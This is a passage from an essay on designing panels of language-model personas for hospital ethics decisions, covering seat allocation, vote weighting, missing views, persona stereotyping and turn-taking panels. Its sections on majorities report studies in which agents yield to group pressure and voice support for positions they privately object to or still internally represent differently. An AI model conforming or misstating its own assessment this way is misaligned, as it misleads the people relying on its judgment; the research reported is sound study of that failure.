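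Firmer instructions would give seat numbers more influence over the panel's conclusion and the debate less. If each persona's instructions fixed its vote completely, the hospital could get the same result by counting seats, without a debate. A reader of the transcript might not notice that the votes were fixed, because two other language models rated the debates in which nobody changed sides at least as highly for reasoning, respect and responsiveness as ordinary ones.

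### Majorities and lone dissenters

An extra seat could also affect the result by putting pressure on the other members. Wang and Koch tested this in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), using moral dilemmas and groups of four agents, all running on the same model. One agent judged the dilemma on a seven-point scale. The other three then argued for positions the researchers had assigned, ranging from all in support to all opposed, and the first agent judged again. The more capable models tended to resist a majority but give in to a unanimous group. One of these models became more confident in its original view when a single agent sided with it against the other two.

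A view's first ally may therefore help it more than its second or third. This is a reason to give care ethics two seats rather than one, although the ally could also come from another view. For example, a Kantian would side with the natural-law persona on the comforting lie.

Wang and Koch also found that models moved more readily towards nearby positions. They closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap when an argument supported a position within two points of their own, but only 7 to 24 per cent when the position was at least four points away. A large group of utilitarians may therefore win over a virtue ethicist who half agrees with them but have little effect on a Catholic whose views are much further from theirs.

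In a study with no assigned views, almost all the models ended up agreeing with the majority. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five different models debate 1,000 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models disagreed at first on 636 dilemmas and reached unanimity on 583 of those. Starting in the minority multiplied a model's odds of switching by about 27, which would raise a 2 per cent chance to about 35 per cent. Some of this switching may not be due to pressure from the majority, because a model that gives an unusual answer might drop it anyway when asked again. The study had no sealed monologues with which to check.

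The number of agents who hold a view has an uneven effect. Hao and colleagues showed an agent four other agents' answers to a factual question and varied how many were correct.

| Correct answers among the four | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

The first correct answer raised accuracy by 8 points and the second by 47. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found a similar S-shaped curve for opinions in older models. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually kept its opinion until more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its opinion even when only a minority disagreed. On a ten-seat panel, each agent has nine peers, so more than 70 per cent means at least seven. With a model like Gemini 1.5 Flash, raising a bloc from three seats to five might add almost no pressure, while raising it from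 six to seven might add a lot.

Adding opponents can make an agent less likely to change its answer. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), scripted agents unanimously gave a wrong answer to a factual question that the tested agent had already answered correctly. Against three scripted agents, between 8 and 90 per cent of the tested agents switched to the wrong answer, depending on the model. Gemma, one of the four models tested, switched 25 per cent of the time against three opponents but only 8 per cent of the time against five.

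The label on an argument also affects whether agents switch sides. Jang and colleagues showed their nuclear-power agents the same opposing argument under different labels. In the main model, 75 per cent switched when the argument had no named source, but only 18 per cent did when the label attributed it to another participant. Panels that name every speaker, as Zohny's did, may therefore be less affected by this pressure than the other experiments suggest.

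Agents that give in to the group may not have been persuaded. Ni and Zou examined models' internal activity on questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the group's wrong answer often still represented the original middle step (Spain, in this example) internally. This is a reason not to treat agreement as persuasion, though it doesn't prove that the models privately believed their first answer.

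A view with four fifths of the seats can apparently go mostly unspoken if its agents think they are outnumbered. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), each simulated group had 20 agents, and 16 of them were given a private objection to a rule, such as a return to the office five days a week. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of the objectors' statements in the discussion were neutral about the rule or supported it. The instructions encouraged this by telling objectors that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to agree with the rule, but the range was still 52 to 92 per cent without those two prompts.

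A hospital can reduce this problem by collecting private ballots, as Zohny did, and by not telling the panel to reach consensus. It could also hold a private vote before the debate and compare it with the final one to see how much the panel's votes changed. Only a control such as the sealed monologue, though, could show whether the other members caused the change.

### A possible lean towards utilitarianism

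Discussion itself may favour utilitarianism, one of the five views. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas alone, and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help more people, groups found the harm more acceptable than single agents did. Their judgments did not differ significantly when the harm was less direct, such as harm caused by flipping a switch. Groups of three were not significantly more utilitarian than groups of two.

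Todorov and colleagues found something similar in their self-driving-car dilemmas. On average, the models were about 71 percentage points more likely to spare the larger group than the smaller one before debating, and about 90 points more likely afterwards. Human preferences were more moderate, and the debates moved the models further from them on most of the features tested.

If moral personas drift in the same way, utilitarianism would have an advantage even with equal seats. But Keshmirian and colleagues assigned no moral theories, and they say that the effect of a group's make-up still needs testing. In Zohny's second debate, the consequentialist and the nurse moved the other way, both abandoning the policy that the consequentialist had earlier thought would save the most lives. The hospital shouldn't reduce the utilitarians' seats to correct for a lean that may not exist. It could first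 compare its personas' private votes before and after a range of debates to see whether they tend to move in the same direction.

### Equal seats, unequal influence

Two agents with one seat each can have quite different influence. Anthis and colleagues measured this in 5,947 simulated debates, separate from their 1,000 open-ended ones. Each agent represented an invented person with a preferred way to divide a budget among four priorities. As before, a writer agent produced the final budget.

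The researchers measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one each person wanted. They added up the differences across the four priorities, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. If someone wanted a 40-30-20-10 split and the group chose 25-25-25-25, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the score would be 80.

The researchers varied six things at random. An agent had more influence when its instructions told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferred numbers. Stating the numbers honestly worked better than exaggerating them. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those on Mistral Large had less than agents on any of the other four models. Whether an agent argued with logic or with personal stories made no significant difference.

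The hospital can easily equalise several of these by setting one word limit, rotating the speaking order, using the same base model for every seat, and requiring every persona to state its preferred option in the same format. The word limit may matter even when the panel votes, because Todorov and colleagues found that longer arguments were associated with more switching.

Differences in cooperativeness are harder to remove because they may be part of the views. A care ethicist whose instructions stress trust and relationships will probably compromise more easily than a Kantian with a list of forbidden actions. If the result from the budget debates carries over, the Kantian will have more influence with the same number of seats. Making the Kantian more agreeable would balance the panel but misrepresent Kantian ethics.

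Even this experiment doesn't settle how much giving a moral theory a seat changes the panel's conclusion. A better test would keep the dilemma, personas and base model fixed, change only the number of seats per theory, and run each version many times, with sealed monologues for comparison.

### One voice per view, with weights at the vote

An extra seat normally gives a view more speaking time, another vote, and more power to pressure the other panelists. The arguments for the different seat rules rarely justify all three. A view's popularity may entitle its holders to more votes, but it is no reason to hear the same arguments five times. A designer who has high credence in utilitarianism has reason to give it more weight in the decision, but not to let several utilitarians pressure a lone Catholic into agreeing.

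The hospital could therefore give each view one speaker with the same speaking time, hold a private ballot, and apply the weights only when counting the votes. One debate would then give a result for every seat rule. The table shows these results for Zohny's votes and the hospital's weights, treating the consequentialist as the utilitarian and the Catholic as natural law. This assumes that the Catholic and care ethicist would have voted the same way in the second debate as in the first, and the Kantian the same way in the first as in the second.

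| Weights | Votes from the first debate | Votes from the second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lottery 60%, dynamic 20%, one-shot 20% | Lottery 60%, one-shot 40% |
| Population share | Lottery 62%, dynamic 21%, one-shot 17% | Lottery 71%, one-shot 29% |
| Credence | Dynamic 40%, lottery 30%, one-shot 30% | Lottery 56%, one-shot 44% |

The lottery wins in five of the six cases. In the other, which uses credence weights and the first debate's votes, dynamic prognosis wins, but only because its opponents split between two similar policies. Those opponents have 60 per cent of the vote between them, so a run-off would probably defeat it. In this example, the weights matter only if the consequentialist keeps its original view and the hospital uses a voting rule that lets similar options split the vote. If a hospital published such a table, patients could see whether the disputed choice of weights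 had affected the outcome.

A single speaker can't show the disagreements within a view, which Mansbridge considered the best reason for having several representatives. Two speakers could share the view's speaking time and, if they disagreed, split its weight. A single speaker may also have no ally, and agents seem most likely to give in when they have none. Showing each agent its own opening statement before the ballot might make this less likely, but it could also stop the agent from learning anything.

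Weighting also magnifies random variation. If natural law has 46 per cent of the weight and one agent casts its vote, a single odd answer can decide the result. The hospital could rerun the debate ten times and split the weight in proportion to the agent's votes. If the agent chose the lottery seven times, the lottery would get 32.2 of natural law's 46 points.

Separating speech from votes is hardest when the panel is supposed to bargain, as in a moral parliament. Agents need to know the weights to judge what a deal is worth, but an agent that knows it faces a 46 per cent bloc may give in for that reason alone. If a writer or moderator produces the result, as in the debates run by Anthis and colleagues, there are no votes to weight. The hospital would have to tell the language model producing the result how much each view counts, and trust it to apply those weights.

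## Views left without a seat

Weighting the votes can't help a view that no agent represents. If the hospital's panel has no care ethicist, care ethics has no vote, and perhaps nobody will make its arguments. Views go *unseated* for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### How a view ends up unseated

Sometimes a view is left out because nobody thinks of it. Many families believe that relatives should decide about a patient's medical treatment together, and that leaving the choice to the patient alone is unkind. A designer working from a philosophy textbook might never list this view, and so couldn't report that it was missing.

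A designer may also merge a view into a similar one, for example by giving care ethics and virtue ethics a single persona that talks mostly about character. Mansbridge gives a real example of how merging can hide disagreement. The Illinois Commission on the Status of Women had 16 members, one of them a Black woman, when it debated a bill that would require an accused rapist to show that the victim had consented. Black women had particular reasons to hesitate about the bill, including the history of lynching and police racism. Mansbridge couldn't tell whether the commission had discussed those reasons.

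A view with few supporters can be rounded down to zero seats, as care ethics is when the hospital divides ten seats by population. In this case, the designer knows about the view and may have nothing against it.

Designers leave some views out on purpose. A hospital, for example, might refuse a seat to the view that disabled patients' lives are worth less. But people also exclude views for bad reasons, and can pass this off as an oversight. *Exclusion by Design* uses the term "bad faith exclusion" for cases where those in power don't want a marginalised group's interests represented. A designer who disliked natural law could leave it off the list and say they hadn't thought of it.

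Finally, some stakeholders can't speak for themselves. Suppose the hospital's surgeons practise on live pigs, or its doctors use last-resort antibiotics freely, which helps today's patients but breeds infections that doctors won't be able to treat in future patients. The pigs and future patients have interests but no moral theory to put on the list. A utilitarian may well bring up the pigs' pain, so a panel without a seat for animals can still include the view that animals matter.

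### Can somebody else make the argument?

The optimistic answer is that other participants can make a missing view's arguments. If people draw on several discourses at once, as Dryzek and Niemeyer hold, those arguments can come from someone who only partly shares the view. The base model was also trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, so any persona it plays may raise arguments from other views. A Kantian persona, for example, might object to abandoning a patient on a ventilator in much the same way as a Catholic persona would.

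Dryzek and Niemeyer open with the example of the singer Bono, who has said that he represents many people in Africa who have no voice and who never asked him to. They think this makes some sense if he represents a *discourse* about Africa, in which Africans are victims of an unjust world and have a claim on the conscience of the rich. The discourse gets a famous advocate, but it may be only weakly present in Africa itself, and it allows Africans little power to act for themselves.

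Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, distinguishes two things people may want from representation. In a *politics of ideas*, an assembly should contain the full range of citizens' opinions, whoever voices them. In 1861, John Stuart Mill argued that an assembly should represent minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but he showed no interest in whether its members came from minority groups. In a *politics of presence*, the assembly must also include members of long-excluded groups.

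Phillips thinks presence matters more for some groups than for others. An agricultural expert could plausibly represent farmers' interests, but it is much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives. One reason is that a perspective is what someone sees from a particular position, so outsiders can't investigate it the way they can investigate an interest. The other is that when a group has long been excluded, decisions made without it tend to be paternalistic and are probably skewed, however well informed the outsiders are.

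By this standard, no persona makes anyone present. However well a disability-rights persona argues, disabled patients are still absent. In a later interview, Asenbaum and Phillips return to the distinction, and Phillips says that ideas and presence "are not exclusive alternatives". The hospital could therefore use personas for the ideas and still invite disabled patients to the committee that makes the decision.

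Phillips also explains that it hardly matters who representatives are if they only carry out a programme agreed in advance. Their identity matters most when they use their own judgment, because judgment depends on experience. A persona that repeats the principles in its instructions is like a representative carrying out an agreed programme. When the debate reaches something the instructions don't cover, the model has to improvise with no experience to draw on.

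Mansbridge reaches a similar conclusion by looking at cases. She thinks a group most needs its own members in a debate when it distrusts the people who would otherwise speak for it, or when its interests are *uncrystallised*, meaning the issue is too new for parties and candidates to have taken positions on it.

Someone has to notice that an argument applies before it can do any good. In 1993, Senator Jesse Helms tried to renew a design patent for an emblem featuring the Confederate flag by attaching an amendment to an unrelated bill. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate, noticed it and argued against it so forcefully that enough senators changed their votes to defeat it. Any of them could have made her argument, and many evidently found it convincing once they heard it, but Mansbridge thinks the amendment would have passed unnoticed without her.

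Mansbridge's example of distrust concerns Birch Bayh, the senator most sympathetic to the Equal Rights Amendment in 1970. He suggested wording taken from an existing part of the Constitution, and the campaigners rejected it as too weak. They distrusted him, especially because a young man on his staff had reportedly called them hysterical. Mansbridge believes that a woman senator they trusted might have persuaded them, and that the states would very probably have ratified the amendment with the new wording. This is speculative, but the mechanism is plausible. Similarly, Catholic patients who distrust the hospital won't be reassured that a Kantian persona argued for them.

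Language models also seem to offer fewer views by default than they can produce. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions and measured how far apart the opinions in their answers were. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference. Giving it an occupation in one sentence, such as elementary school teacher, increased the variety two and a half times as much as the best of the simpler methods. Adding age, race and other details didn't consistently help, and with some models it reduced the variety. The personas were based on jobs rather than moral theories, and varied opinions aren't necessarily good ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a panel will produce a missing view by itself.

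Even when another persona raises a missing view's reason, it may change that reason. A Catholic natural-law persona would say that taking a ventilator from a living patient is wrong. A utilitarian persona speaking on its behalf might say instead that withdrawal would distress Catholic families. The panel can then weigh the families' distress against the lives saved, which the Catholic persona would say nobody should do. The missing view also has no vote, however well the utilitarian argues for it.

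If a well-documented moral theory has no seat but a similar view does, the seated personas can probably supply most of its arguments. For example, a virtue ethicist and a nurse might present much of the case for care ethics. More is likely to be missed when the people left out have reasons that come from experience, or when the question is new and nobody has yet written the arguments down.

### When the persona is a caricature

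Giving a group a persona doesn't help much if the model misrepresents the group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers checked which set of answers the personas' answers resembled.

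For several groups, the personas sounded more like outsiders imitating those groups than like members of them. One persona with impaired vision, when asked about immigration, began by explaining that it couldn't see the border. When the personas were asked what life is like for someone in their group, those with impaired vision sounded more like outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures on each of four models), and non-binary personas did in 16.

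Wang and colleagues blame the training data. People rarely state their identity when they write, so text that mentions a group is often written by somebody outside it. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which *flattens* a group by erasing the differences among its members. When the researchers sorted answers to each question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three.

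The remedies tested helped only partly. Giving a persona a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man", usually made it sound more like members of the group. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output made it incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's on most measures.

These models date from 2023, but newer ones have related problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared the answers of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with real survey answers. Political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. The larger models exaggerated this link at least as much as the smallest.

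*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) seems to find the opposite. In tests that included trolley-style moral dilemmas, the personas of substantially different groups were often nearly identical. The two results are compatible if models exaggerate the differences that people often write about and miss the others. Models can also exaggerate the difference between groups by flattening differences within them. If every conservative persona gives one answer and every liberal persona gives another, politics explains all the variation among the personas, even if real conservatives disagree with each other.

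All this research concerns social groups, and moral theories may fare better. Kantians have defended their view at length under that label, so a model has plenty of text by Kantians. The worry is greater for the hospital's stakeholder seats and for religious patients whose beliefs differ from their religion's official doctrine. Asking for more personas won't fix this. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) points out that further answers from one model are repeated samples from a single system, not additional independent respondents.

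Basing personas on real opinions increases their variety but may not make them deliberate as people do. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers sorted people's survey answers into five clusters per topic and wrote a persona from each. The diversity score before discussion rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, compared with roughly 18.8 for people. In human assemblies, discussion brings members' policy preferences together more than their opinions on the underlying considerations. In the pilot, the models' opinions on the considerations shifted, but their preferences showed no clear change. The pilot had only 60 deliberations, but it suggests that a panel could accept a new persona's reasons without changing its vote.

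*Justice After Identity* (2026) recommends testing personas whose identities pull in different directions. The hospital could write one for a devout Catholic intensive-care nurse who has watched families beg for treatment to stop. If it sounds just like the plain Catholic persona, the model is probably relying on a stereotype. *Justice After Identity* also argues that even a perfect imitation couldn't replace participation, because people have political standing as well as opinions. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues use the term epistemic injustice for a related wrong, in which models systematically misrepresent certain groups as sources of knowledge. A disabled patient might reasonably object more to a bad persona than to an empty seat, because readers can at least see that a seat is empty.

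### Refusing a view

Some views seem too abhorrent to have a seat at all. The philosopher John Rawls offered a well-known test in *Political Liberalism*, published in 1993. Reasonable people, in Rawls's sense, meet two conditions:

1. They are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation, and to keep to them if others do.
2. They accept that free and thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, and so don't try to use the state's power to impose their whole moral outlook on others.

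A view can pass this test and still be false. A Catholic and a utilitarian can each think the other is badly mistaken but reasonable. The view that disabled patients' lives are worth less fails the first condition, because it denies those patients equal standing.

Other cases are much less clear. Some utilitarians want to rank treatments by the quality-adjusted years of life they add, and many disabled people object that this values their years below other people's. Some Catholics want the law to forbid assisted dying even for people who reject the religious reasons for the ban. A strict designer could deny both views a seat, but the panel would then lose two of its five views, including the most widely held. A designer who already doubted natural law would probably find it easy to justify excluding it.

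Rawls meant the test for people deciding how to use political power, and did not propose it as a condition for speaking in public. The hospital could likewise apply the test to votes and a looser one to speech. A devil's advocate could then present a view that failed the test for votes, so a view wrongly denied a vote would still be heard.

The hospital also shouldn't let the designer decide alone. Mansbridge suggests three questions for identifying groups that may deserve guaranteed representation. Does the normal process give the group fewer representatives than chance would? Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves? Is there evidence that dominant groups ever deliberately made it difficult or illegal for them to do so? If the answers are all yes, refusing the group a seat deserves particular suspicion. But a racist party that a government once banned could also answer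 yes to all three, so the questions are useful only for deciding when somebody else should check the decision, not for judging whether a view is abhorrent. The check could be done by an ethics committee that includes people the view would harm and people who hold similar but milder views.

### Ways to bring a view back

A *reserved seat* works well for a view whose share of seats would otherwise round to zero. But it gives people a reason to split one view into several to gain seats, and it can't help a view nobody has thought of. Mansbridge adds that people may stop checking a representative who resembles them. Her argument also implies that a reserved seat should end when the barriers that justified it are gone, so the hospital could state a reason and a review date for each one.

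A *proxy* can represent those who can't speak for themselves. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) defines representation as making an absent individual's preferences present through an agent, and reports training language models to do this for particular people. Someone can check such an agent against what the person wants, but nobody can do that for a pig or for a patient born in 2090. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes *delegates*, which reproduce people's stated preferences, from *trustees*, which act in people's best interests even when those differ from their preferences. A proxy for animals or future people has to be a trustee, so somebody must first decide what those interests are.

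The designer's choices will then matter a great deal. In *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026), design researchers discussed how AI might represent other species in crisis planning. They found that people could express a species' perspective indirectly, without giving it a voice, but that once the species had a voice or a body, the result depended heavily on design choices. A pig persona that pleads for its life would affect the panel differently from one that calmly reports stress hormones. The hospital might do better to add a page on pigs' welfare to the briefing and require every persona to address it.

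Proxies also need a rule for how many votes they get. Allotting seats by number would give future patients nearly the whole panel, since they may outnumber present ones many times over. Allotting seats by credence doesn't work either, because credence is confidence that a moral view is correct, and stakeholders aren't views. It seems safer to let a proxy speak without voting, and have the representatives of the moral views decide how much weight to give the interests it speaks for.

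The hospital could also use *an agent that searches for missing views*. The system in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) is close to this. For each situation, a model writes six contrasting ethical perspectives of about 180 words, each with its core values and a stakeholder role such as parent, patient or community leader. This is quick, and it might well have produced the view of the family that wants to decide together. But the model will tend to miss whatever its training data lacks, and nothing guarantees that six is the right number. Yao's results suggest asking for particular speakers instead of diverse perspectives in general. They also suggest searching in more than one format, because single answers, repeated questioning and group discussions produced largely different opinions.

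A designer who notices a gap during the debate can add a persona midway. *Perspectra* (2025) describes a tool for developing research ideas in which users choose expert agents and can open a "What-if" panel of alternative viewpoints. Adding personas is useful when the aim is to find arguments, but it is riskier before a vote, because a designer could bring in an ally for the losing side. The newcomer would also speak late, and late speakers had more influence in the budget debates run by Anthis and colleagues. To avoid both problems, the hospital could let the newcomer speak without a vote, then rerun the debate from the beginning with it included.

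*An open call for objections* is the only one of these remedies that doesn't rely on the designer or the model to think of the missing view. The hospital would publish the transcript and ask patients and staff which arguments it lacked. Low and colleagues let users correct their own agents, and an open call would give people without agents a similar chance. The replies will come mostly from people with time and strong feelings, and a campaign group could send hundreds. The hospital should therefore judge each objection by whether it is new, regardless of how many people sent it.

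Finally, the hospital can *rerun the panel with one view removed or added*. With five views, running the full panel and each of the five smaller panels 20 times would take 120 debates. This would test whether the remaining personas can voice an absent view. The hospital could remove the natural-law persona and count how often anyone still argued that withdrawing a ventilator is wrong in itself, and check whether the winning policy changed. Zohny swapped two personas at once, so that experiment couldn't separate their effects. Removing one view at a time can also miss an argument's influence. If the Kantian and the Catholic make the same argument, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would eliminate the argument.

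### Taking turns

A view held by too few people to get a seat on every panel could get one on some panels. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) studies this for permanent assemblies, where new panels of citizens replace earlier ones. The German-speaking community of Belgium set up such an assembly in 2019. In the paper's example, a population consists of four groups, with a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the people. A panel of four should have two members from the largest group and one from the next largest. The two smallest groups take turns filling the remaining seat.

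For a population of *n* people, Kalaycı and Micha want a series of panels to meet three conditions:

1. *Each panel is representative.* On a panel of *k* members, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people gets a seat, and a group *q* times that size gets *q* seats.
2. *The panels so far are representative together.* After any number of panels, the same rule holds as if they were one large panel.
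3. *Everyone has an equal chance.* Over the whole series, each person is equally likely to serve.

Suppose this were done with the hospital's views and three panels of ten. One panel is too small to guarantee care ethicists a seat, and two panels together still guarantee a seat only to groups of at least 5 per cent. Three panels have 30 seats, which lowers the threshold to 3.3 per cent, so care ethics is certain to have had a seat by the third panel.

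| Moral view | Share | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural law | 46% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Utilitarianism | 21% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Kantian ethics | 17% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Virtue ethics | 12% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Care ethics | 4% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is easy because each person holds exactly one of five views. Real people differ by degrees, so Kalaycı and Micha assume that someone can measure the distance between any two people, where a short distance means that one could represent the other well. They then settle for approximate representation. For any group large enough to deserve a seat, the best representative is the person with the smallest distance to the group member furthest from them. An approximation factor of 3 means that at least one member of the group has a representative within three times that distance.

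The strength of the approximation guarantee depends on what the organisers require. If they want each panel and the complete series to be representative, the approximation factor stays below a fixed number, even under a stronger standard that gives larger groups more seats. It also stays below a fixed number if they require only the running total after each panel to be representative. If they require both every panel and every running total to be representative, the guarantee becomes much weaker, because each extra panel multiplies the bound by about four. These are worst-case bounds, so actual panels could do much better. All three methods give everyone an equal chance of serving.

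Turn-taking has a weakness when the panels decide different things. Care ethics might be absent for the decisions on ventilators and dementia, then get its seat when the panel discusses parking charges. A real assembly can't easily avoid this, but the hospital could run all three panels on the same dilemma and add up the 30 votes. Each debate would still have only ten speakers, and care ethics would take part in one of the three debates. Turn-taking can't help a view that nobody has listed or measured, and the hospital shouldn't use it to admit a view that was refused for good reason.

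### What to publish about omissions

The hospital should publish a list of the views it considered and left out, with the reason for each and the name of whoever decided. For a merged view, the hospital should say which persona was meant to cover it and where the view and the persona differ. For a refused view, it should describe the view in words its holders would accept and say which test the view failed. If a proxy spoke for animals or future people, readers need to know who wrote the proxy's instructions and what they assumed about the interests of those animals or people.

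The hospital can't list views that nobody thought of, but it can describe how it searched for views. It should say whom it consulted, which groups didn't reply, and whether people who hold each seated view checked the persona representing it. It could also add objections it receives after the vote to the list.

On a ten-seat panel with seats allotted by population share, care ethics might get no seat because only 4 per cent of patients hold the view, which rounds to zero. The entry for care ethics could include this reason and the number of times the winning policy changed when the hospital added a care ethicist and reran the debate 20 times. If the policy changed in six of those reruns, patients would have good reason to ask for another vote.
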